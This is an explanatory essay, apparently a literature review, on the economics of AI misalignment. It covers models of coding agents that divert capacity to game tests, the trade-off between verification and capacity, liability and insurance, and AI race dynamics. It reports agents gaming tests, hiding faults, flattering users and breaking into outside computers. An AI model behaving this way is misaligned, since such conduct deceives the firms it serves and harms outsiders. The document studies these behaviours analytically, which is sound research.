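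The equilibrium at 35% is unstable. If agents expected slightly more or less diversion than that, their choices would push actual diversion even further from 35% than they expected. Near the other two equilibria, small errors in expectations die away. Pinter does not model how an economy would reach one equilibrium rather than another.

The number of equilibria depends on *ψ*, the weight on the score. Below about 0.0167, the only equilibrium has zero diversion. Between 0.0167 and 0.020, that equilibrium still exists, but there are also two with a lot of diversion, because even an agent below the threshold will divert capacity if it expects enough others to. Above about 0.0272, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains. If *ψ* rose gradually past that point, diversion would jump from about 15% of capacity to about 90%, even though the agents had become only slightly more misaligned.

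This jump requires extreme assumptions about risk. If the chance of a common loss doesn't depend on diversion, there is only one equilibrium, but in the example that chance reaches 50% once agents divert 14% of capacity. Pinter also derives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium. With the example's other numbers, this condition holds whenever the loss destroys less than 58% of income.

### Why firms may install too much capacity

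Owners also have to decide how much capacity to install. An owner in the model knows that its agent will divert some of any new capacity and allows for that. But one firm is too small to affect wages or the common risk, so the owner ignores both. When all firms expand together, both of them change, and society gains less from the expansion than the owners expected. The difference has three parts:

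- The price gap arises because expansion raises the demand for programmers and so their wages. More expensive programmers make useful work less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than the owners had allowed for. The higher wages are not themselves a loss to society, since workers receive them.
- The incentive gap arises because more capacity leads to more total diversion and a greater chance of a common loss. Agents then expect firms to keep less of their profit, and divert more.
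- The direct-risk gap is the greater chance that people lose part of their income.

In an example with milder risk, Pinter assumes that a common loss destroys half of income. Agents divert 34% of capacity. He measures costs and benefits in units where 0.01 is worth about 1% of people's current consumption. At the level owners choose, another unit of capacity costs 0.200 and brings owners 0.200, but is worth only 0.141 to society. The best level for society would be 14% lower.

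By his formulas, the direct-risk gap accounts for about 0.044 of the missing 0.059, the price gap for 0.012 and the incentive gap for 0.003. Three quarters of the problem is therefore an ordinary externality, like pollution, and the rest comes from how agents respond to wages and risk.

The price gap also depends on the order of events. It would disappear if owners had to hire programmers before the agents allocated capacity, but the other two gaps would remain and firms would still install too much capacity. None of this holds at a fragile equilibrium like the one at 35%, where a small increase in capacity would raise welfare instead.

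A loss common to all firms can reduce diversion for a while. In a version of the model where households save to build capacity, a loss of 20% of income cuts the next period's capacity by 20%. Useful capacity becomes scarcer, so the share that agents divert falls from 10% to 7.5%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Both rise again as households rebuild capacity. Pinter leaves open whether firms install too much capacity in this version.

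### A second sector can reverse the result

Suppose an economy makes its final product from software and devices, and firms in both sectors use agents. If device makers install more capacity, devices become more plentiful and the relative price of software rises. Useful work on software then earns more, so software agents divert less. Device agents divert more, but this increase can be smaller than the decrease among software agents.

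In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare by 0.011. Each extra unit of software capacity increases diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare by 0.066. The economy therefore has too little capacity in devices and too much in software.

About 94% of the gain from device capacity comes from the price effect. A device maker doesn't count the useful work its expansion causes in software firms, so it installs too little capacity. Welfare can therefore rise even when diversion doesn't fall. Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the two agents' scores, and a small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14.

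The reversal occurs only if device agents have very few ways to game their tests. In the example, the reward for diverting more capacity halves once a device agent has diverted 0.0001 units out of about 0.41. When Pinter raised the 0.0001 to 0.03, a small expansion in devices lowered welfare. The reversal also disappears when software and devices are easy to substitute for each other, because the price of software then rises too little to make up for higher wages, and software agents divert more.

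These differences matter to a government that wants to charge firms for installing capacity. In the example, a small charge on software capacity raises welfare and a small charge on device capacity lowers it. The same charge on both raises welfare, and did so in all 27 combinations. But the benefit is small. A common charge of about 10% of the cost of the last unit of capacity raised welfare as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption would.

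### When one controller runs many agents

The model assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. In practice, many firms may get their agents from the same developer, which might coordinate how the agents use their capacity. Pinter considers a controller that chooses for a whole group of firms and values the sum of their profits and proxy scores.

A controller large enough to affect wages gains something from diversion, because lower demand for programmers reduces what its firms pay them. But it also bears more of the common risk, since a disaster would hit all of its firms. The effect of putting more firms under one controller therefore depends on how dangerous diversion is. It would increase diversion in the example with milder risk, but reduce it in the example with three equilibria, where a loss destroys almost everything.

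### Spending on verification

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. In the model, each unit of verification cuts the weight the agent puts on its score by 63%, and each unit costs more than the last. A single firm weighs this cost against the profit it expects at current wages.

But when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so firms compete for programmers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable than each owner had expected, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. Without common risk, firms would buy slightly too much verification, and people would be better off if every firm bought a little less. With common risk, extra verification also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not be larger than the wage effect.

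In Pinter's numerical example, his formulas put the wage effect of an extra unit of verification at −0.006 and the benefit from lower risk at about 0.024, so welfare rises by about 0.018. Different assumptions about risk could turn this small gain into a loss.

Shifting money from capacity to verification has a more reliable benefit. In the same example, each firm chooses about 1.2 units of capacity and 0.8 of verification, and its agent diverts 0.44 units. At the margin, one unit of verification then costs as much as 0.54 units of capacity, so if every firm buys 0.01 more verification and 0.0054 less capacity, total spending stays the same. If the common risk also stayed the same, useful work would not change either, because each agent would divert 0.0054 fewer units, which equals the cut in capacity.

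The common risk then falls, so people expect smaller losses and agents do slightly more useful work. The gain is 0.037 for each unit of verification, about twice the gain from buying more verification without cutting capacity. Pinter proves that a small shift from capacity to verification raises welfare if diversion makes a common loss more likely, owners have already chosen the most profitable mix, agents divert some capacity, and the equilibrium isn't fragile. This holds even in a sector like devices, where more capacity would also be good. The proof does not cover a government subsidy for verification, which would probably change spending on capacity differently.

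### Estimates from language models

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked four language models (Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) for plausible numbers, three times each. He asked them to imagine 10,000 British software firms, each using a coding agent for 1,000 hours over a year. The main questions were how much of that time the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and what share of income would survive such a loss.

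With the central answers as inputs, the economic model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%.

These inputs are language models' guesses, not measurements. The low diversion is mostly an assumption, because the answers put it between 1% and 6.5% before the calculation, and common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points. Some answers counted gaming tests inside a firm as diversion, while others referred to attacks on shared systems. Twelve similar answers are also weaker evidence than they appear, since the language models learned from much of the same text.

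The less optimistic answers lead to very different results. Of the 36 scenarios the language models also supplied, one had about a 68% chance of a common loss and another about 83%. Pinter found three equilibria by combining extreme values from one answer's ranges, a combination no language model had proposed.

On the central guesses, diversion reduces output by 0.1% to 0.7%, and the expected common loss is 0.01% to 0.24% of income. These losses look tiny next to the coding example, where a 5% fault rate costs the developer 35% of the value of the agent's work. One reason is that AI has a minor role in production in Pinter's calculation, so losing 10% of useful capacity reduces output by only about 1%. Another is that diverted capacity is merely wasted unless it leads to a common loss, whereas each faulty coding task also costs $600 later.

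### Agents that don't value profit

Wages and prices influence the agent only because it values the firm's profit. Pinter suggests that it might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. But Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* argues that training optimises for measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. A coding agent trained on these measures rather than on profit has no obvious reason to respond to a change in programmers' wages.

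The results are sensitive to this assumption. Halving the agent's weight on profit has the same effect on its choice as doubling *ψ*. In the example with three equilibria, reducing the weight on profit by about 16% would be enough to leave only the high-diversion equilibrium. An agent that gave profit no weight would divert everything, however cheap programmers became. Since firms in the model can't produce without useful AI, output would stop, and an owner who foresaw this would install no capacity.

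A more realistic agent might value doing its tasks properly as well as passing tests, without knowing or caring what the tasks earn. It would ignore both the fall in wages and the risk to the firm's income. Price discipline and the feedback from shared risk would disappear, and there would be only one equilibrium. The price gap and the incentive gap would also disappear. The argument for more device capacity would no longer hold, because the software agent wouldn't respond to a higher price. The reason to think that firms buy too much verification would also disappear. The direct-risk gap would remain, so firms could still install too much capacity.

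### Owners who don't know the objective

The owner in the model knows exactly how much weight its agent gives to the score, but real owners may not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) says economics assumes that people can describe the world to one another in a shared language even when they know different things, and argues that agentic AI disrupts the trust built on that language. If so, an owner can't be sure what its agent is trying to achieve.

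Once the capacity is in place, the model's results (the threshold, price discipline and the three equilibria) don't depend on what the owner knows about the agent's objective, because the owner hires programmers after seeing how much useful capacity is left.

An owner's mistaken belief about diversion does matter when the owner decides how much capacity to install. In the overinvestment example with one sector, an owner who wrongly believed that the agent would divert nothing would overestimate the return on the last unit of capacity by about 10%. Trusting owners would therefore install even more than Pinter's owners do. Owners who were too suspicious would install less, which could offset the other reasons for overinvestment. The proof about shifting money to verification would not apply directly to either group, because it assumes that owners have correctly balanced spending on capacity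 and verification.

The model also keeps the agent's objective fixed unless the owner pays to change it. The result for devices depends heavily on this, since Pinter assumes that existing agents get more capacity but no more opportunities to raise their scores. If extra capacity brought in new agents, each with its own tests to game, he does not know whether expanding capacity would still raise welfare. Retraining could also push the objective in either direction. A developer that rewarded test scores more heavily might, without any owner choosing it, push *ψ* past the point where the low-diversion equilibrium disappears.

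### Workers who can go elsewhere

The fall in wages depends on a fixed supply of labour. If programmers could always earn the same wage in other work, they would leave when demand fell, and firms would have to keep paying the old wage. With Pinter's other numbers unchanged, diversion in the three equilibria would then be about 3%, 31% and 93% of capacity, instead of 3%, 35% and 87%. The fall in wages therefore makes hardly any difference when diversion is low. It has a larger effect in the bad equilibrium, where it reduces diversion but still leaves most capacity diverted.

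With a constant wage, the price gap would disappear, because owners would be right to take the wage as given. Firms would also lose their reason to buy too much verification. The two gaps that come from common risk would remain, and shifting money from capacity to verification would still be beneficial. Pinter does not test this case. In his version with saving, households can choose how much to work, but they always choose the same amount.

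He finds that when AI takes over tasks that people used to do, reducing the share that needs labour from 65% to 55% with capacity fixed, output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. Diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Wages restrain the agents less than before, but the stronger effect is that useful work pays better because AI can do more of it. If firms responded by installing more capacity, diversion could rise again.

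## Whether self-interest leads developers to align their systems

Firms in Pinter's model install too much capacity because each one ignores the risk that its agent creates for the others. But a developer also has good selfish reasons to fix its system. Cutting the coding agent's fault rate from 5% to 1% raises the developer's monthly return by $28,000, before the cost of the training. If reasons like this are strong enough, nobody has to make AI companies align their systems, because they will do it for the money. The argument has four premises:

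- A misaligned system earns its developer less than an aligned one.
- The developer can detect the misalignment.
- The developer bears the loss that the misalignment causes.
- Repairing the system still pays when the developer has competitors.

If all of these are true, a developer that cares only about profit will remove every fault that does more harm than it would cost to remove.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes one of the strongest arguments that self-interest leads developers to invest in safety, because it applies even to a developer with no legal liability and no reputation to lose. Suppose several travel agencies rent a language model to answer their customers, and the model sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which damages the agencies' reputations. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer invests in safety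 in order to charge them more. Tsoy applies this argument only to everyday errors, not to catastrophic risks.

### What the developer loses and what it can see

Misalignment usually lowers the developer's return, and the loss can be large. But users like some misaligned behaviour. In 2025 they gave good ratings to ChatGPT's flattering answers, and slightly subtler flattery might have made OpenAI money.

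The claim about detection is weaker. All 1,000 of the coding agent's monthly tasks pass the tests, so the developer has to pay for review to find the 50 faulty ones. The developer may also prefer not to look. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that the operator of an AI system may have too little reason to find out whether it harms other people. A developer will eventually hear about many of the faults it has to pay for, because customers ask for refunds, but it is much less likely to hear about faults that only harm other people.

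### Whose goals the system serves

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (by which they mean whoever creates, runs and controls it). Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

One of their examples is Mark, who builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, and he has a self-interested reason to fix the system. If he finds out and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but in the second, self-interest gives Mark no reason to change anything.

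Because people disagree about what they want, Korinek and Balwit's standard for social alignment asks only that an AI system respect the choices on which society broadly agrees. This standard allows some harm to others. For example, a company that improves its product takes sales from its competitors, and most societies accept that. Even this standard may be hard to enforce when the people affected have little influence. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, the communities that the software affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

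In the coding example, suppose each fault also costs outsiders $900. A payroll error, for instance, might cause the customer's employees to miss their rent and pay bank charges. The developer's own cost is still $600 a fault, so the $20 review saves it money only when the fault rate is above 4.2%. The total cost to society is $1,500 a fault, which makes the break-even rate 1.7%. Between those rates, review is worth its cost to society, but the developer won't buy it. At a fault rate of 3%, reviewing everything would catch 24 faults a month. This would cost the developer $20,000 and save it only $14,400, but it would also save outsiders $21,600.

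A developer acting in its own interest can still do outsiders a lot of good, because the same faults hurt both. If each halving of the fault rate costs $5,000 a month, the developer trains its agent from a fault rate of 5% down to about 1%, while the best rate for society is about 0.45%. The developer thus achieves roughly 94% of the gain that society could get from training, without considering outsiders. However, it would have no financial reason to remove faults that hurt only outsiders.

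The share achieved can also make the result look better than it is. If each fault cost outsiders $90,000 instead of $900, the developer would still stop at 1%, and outsiders would lose $900,000 a month.

### Damage larger than the company

A court could order the developer to pay for all of this, but a company can't pay more than it has. Its owners have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to cover the company's remaining debts.

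Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets sells a system that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year. A safeguard that cost $100,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year but save the developer only $5,000. Higher legal damages would make no difference, since the developer couldn't pay them.

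*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making developers of the most advanced AI insure against catastrophes. An insurer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would charge at least $1 million a year, or $500,000 if the developer installed the safeguard. The developer would then save $500,000 in premiums by spending $100,000 on the safeguard. The insurance has to be compulsory, because no developer would voluntarily pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The paper describes AI companies' approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there", and argues that an insurer would not face the same competitive pressure to put money into research instead of safety.

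An insurer would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and to judge whether the safeguard works. It would also have to stay solvent after paying the claim. Insurers can pay for a $1 billion disaster, but not for one that destroys much of the economy.

### Making the developer pay

For smaller harms, Korinek and Balwit describe several ways to give an operator the right incentive. Governments can ban a use of AI or set minimum standards, tax the harmful activity, or give people the right to sue. If outsiders could always recover their $900 from the coding agent's developer, the developer would review its work whenever society wanted it to. If they traced only half of the faults, part of the gap would remain:

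| Who pays the outsiders' $900 | Later cost of a fault to the developer | Developer reviews above |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | $600 | 4.2% |
| Developer, for half of the faults | $1,050 on average | 2.4% |
| Developer, for every fault | $1,500 | 1.7% |

To close the gap in the middle row, a court would have to award $1,800 for each fault that outsiders traced. Fines affect the developer in the same way as damages, and they also depend on somebody discovering the fault.

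A government can avoid that problem by requiring an audit or a review before the work reaches anyone, but it then has to decide how much checking is enough. At a fault rate of 1%, making the developer review every task would cost $20,000 a month and prevent only $12,000 of harm. A developer that had to pay for its faults would look for a cheaper check, such as reviewing only the tasks that an automatic monitor flagged.

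Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to the firms that use its AI model. Strict standards also reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had found that weak standards could lower safety in an earlier model with one developer and one firm. This effect does not appear in Tsoy's model, which includes competition and bargaining over fees.

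The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue. It counts software as a product and lets injured people claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. But it covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, not purely financial harm, so an employee who was paid the wrong wages would need to rely on another law. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage and document the risks in advance. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

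Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises its four layers: internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. Such audits could help a developer find faults it would want to repair anyway, but they wouldn't change who pays the $900.

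### Competition for customers

Competition is often a reason to make a better product. In Tsoy's model, the cost of producing something with an AI system includes the cost of its accidents, which falls as the system gets more safety training:

*cost per unit = a + b ÷ n^β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system, *b* determines how expensive accidents are, and *β* determines how quickly the data reduces them. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. A travel agency that reduces its accidents can serve customers more cheaply and take business from its rivals. Because some of its gain comes from those rivals, it has an extra reason to invest in safety. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

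The developer that supplies the model may invest too little in safety training, though, because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees. Suppose $1 million of training would be worth $1.6 million to the travel agencies, and the developer expects to get half of that in higher fees. It would lose $200,000, so it doesn't do the training. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, which is optimistic given how much reasoning ability some models have lost in safety training.

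*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), makes a different case for competition. They consider a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares the user's goals. If the user's goals are roughly a weighted average of the systems' goals, competition between the providers can leave the user almost as well off as a perfectly aligned system would. For example, a customer might care equally about how fast a program runs and how easy it is to maintain, while one provider's agent prioritizes speed and another's prioritizes maintenance. Each has a reason to supply information the other would prefer to leave out.

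Averaging the goals of many systems doesn't help if they are all misaligned in the same direction. For example, if every agent is trained to pass tests that don't check leap years, the average of their goals won't include getting those dates right. Developers use similar training methods and measures of success, so shared faults of this kind seem quite likely.

### Competition to be first

Alignment work can also delay a release, and a competitor may get ahead in the meantime. Suppose the coding agent's developer needs an extra month to train its agent down to a fault rate of 1%. The developer gives up $65,000 during the delay and then earns about $16,400 a month more, after paying for the training, so it recovers the $65,000 in about four months. But if it permanently loses more than about 18% of its customers to a rival during the delay, it would have done better to release the faulty agent.

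Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a more dangerous race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends their model. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

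A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity", or how much they mind losing to a rival.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is Δ above the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up expects (1 − *e*) × *s* from losing. It could instead win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and it prefers to do so if

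*s − Δ > (1 − e) × s*

which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*. To stay ahead, the leader therefore limits its safety:

*winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, that chance falls to 60%, and if enmity is 0.2, the winner can be completely safe.

The first three premises of the argument from self-interest hold in this race. In a disaster, each team loses everything it could have gained, and every team knows how likely a disaster is. The teams still take the risk because a safer team would lose the race.

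*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of "doom" rises. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

Dziuda explained this seemingly irrational behavior to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that drops out will still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm causes, so it may as well try to win. Suppose three equal firms race for a prize of $100 billion, which the winner gets only if there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 40%, and it would cost each firm $200 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion, and a firm with a one-in-three chance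 expects to lose $60 billion. But if a firm drops out and the chance of disaster falls only to 35%, it expects to lose $70 billion. So each firm stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but they raise it when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the risk if many firms are competing, but increase it if only a few are.

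### How large the pressure might be

Gan quantifies a similar race, in which three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving more slowly gives a company more time to learn about safety before its models become more dangerous, but it delays profits and gives rivals a better chance of winning the market.

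Gan calculates how much safety a month's delay has to buy before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%. A lab that decides alone demands

*hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The hurdle for three labs is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high. The first term is larger than 0.25% because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Most of the rest comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

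| | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. So in this model, the labs race at a pace that is bad even for themselves. A lab that slows down alone reduces risk about a quarter as much as it would if the others had to follow.

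These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that would make the labs spend half of their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the hurdle for a lab deciding alone is 7 times the common one. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. The common rule is also extreme, because 0.06% of computing power is close to a halt.

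### Restraint without a government

Competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy too early when the first to enter the market has a large advantage, even if the timing that maximised their joint profit would also be best for society. But a firm may enter too late if it can learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them.

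In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. Real companies can watch each other and respond, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this can make a big difference. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, at which point the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

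When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not. When it is moderate, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Greater danger therefore makes self-interested firms more careful, with no government involved.

The firms can restrain each other because a lead doesn't last. If one gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses to let safety knowledge and its rival catch up. For example, suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms do when racing. Both firms then prefer the safe pace to racing forever if racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year. Either might still be tempted to get ahead, so this preference alone doesn't guarantee restraint.

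AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The detection premise therefore applies to rivals too, since each developer needs to know what the others are doing.

A laboratory experiment suggests that people in a race respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model also races to catch up. But a company's managers may behave differently, because they have much more to lose than participants in an experiment and more time to think.

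### Which systems survive

A developer's intentions may matter less if the market decides which AI systems last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI systems as populations that reproduce when people deploy and copy them. An aligned copy spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed copy spends them all on reproducing.

To survive, an aligned lineage needs a benefit that other lineages don't get. Being useful to people in general doesn't provide one, because if the lineage's work makes people richer, they can support more AI of every kind, including lineages that contributed nothing.

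Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can make alignment beneficial. Copies of one model depend on the same software and computers, so a single fault can stop them all. If people then restore only the copies that helped them, alignment works as a kind of insurance.

Suppose that in a normal period, each self-directed copy of a system becomes 2 copies and each aligned copy becomes 1.6. In one period in five, there is a failure, after which people restore every aligned copy but only a tenth of the self-directed ones. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if about 91% of its copies are aligned. If people restored 60% of the self-directed copies because they couldn't tell the two kinds apart, a lineage would grow fastest with no aligned copies. A system that could restore itself without human help would also have less reason to be aligned.

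Careful selection by customers could therefore favour aligned systems, even if no developer intended it. But checking an AI system takes effort, and everyone benefits from the better systems that result, so each customer would rather leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao show that this free-riding can gradually destroy the advantage of being aligned. Very heavy penalties don't solve the problem, because when evaluation is imperfect they can favour systems that merely look aligned.

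The model describes very long-run change, and today's developers can redesign a system much faster than selection could change it. But it gives a reason to doubt that customers' preference for useful AI is enough to make developers align their systems, because a coding agent that hides its faults well will sell as readily as an honest one until somebody checks its work.

### A dropped pledge and a call to slow down

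In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise, because Anthropic had presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, and even it would not promise to stop while others continued.

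Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their training later that year, and OpenAI cancelled a flagship model, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers or done badly in alignment tests. A company that refuses to make a general promise to stop may therefore still stop when it sees a specific problem that could seriously harm its interests. This lends some support to the argument from self-interest, at least for harm that a developer can see and expects to suffer itself.

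In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for such a slowdown.

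Developers may call for regulation out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support it because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Critics suspect that the leading companies want government intervention to protect them from new competitors. In both explanations, companies expect to gain from a rule that binds everyone, so their support for one doesn't show that any of them would slow down alone.

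Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one company could achieve. They find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals also slow down in response to a small slowdown when the prize is large compared with what the labs would keep anyway, but speed up when it is smaller.

The White House accord, signed later in September, set no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to leave the race unchanged, although its audits could lead companies to do more safety work. Some of the benefit of that work might be lost if companies then raced faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's share of computing used for safety research was raised from 5% to 25%, the labs responded by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With the same share under a common rule, the chance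 was 4%.

The companies might struggle to agree on a slower pace themselves, because competitors that agree to delay their products can break competition law. Lawyers have already warned that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise concerns under that law. The US Department of Justice judges some joint work on standards case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.
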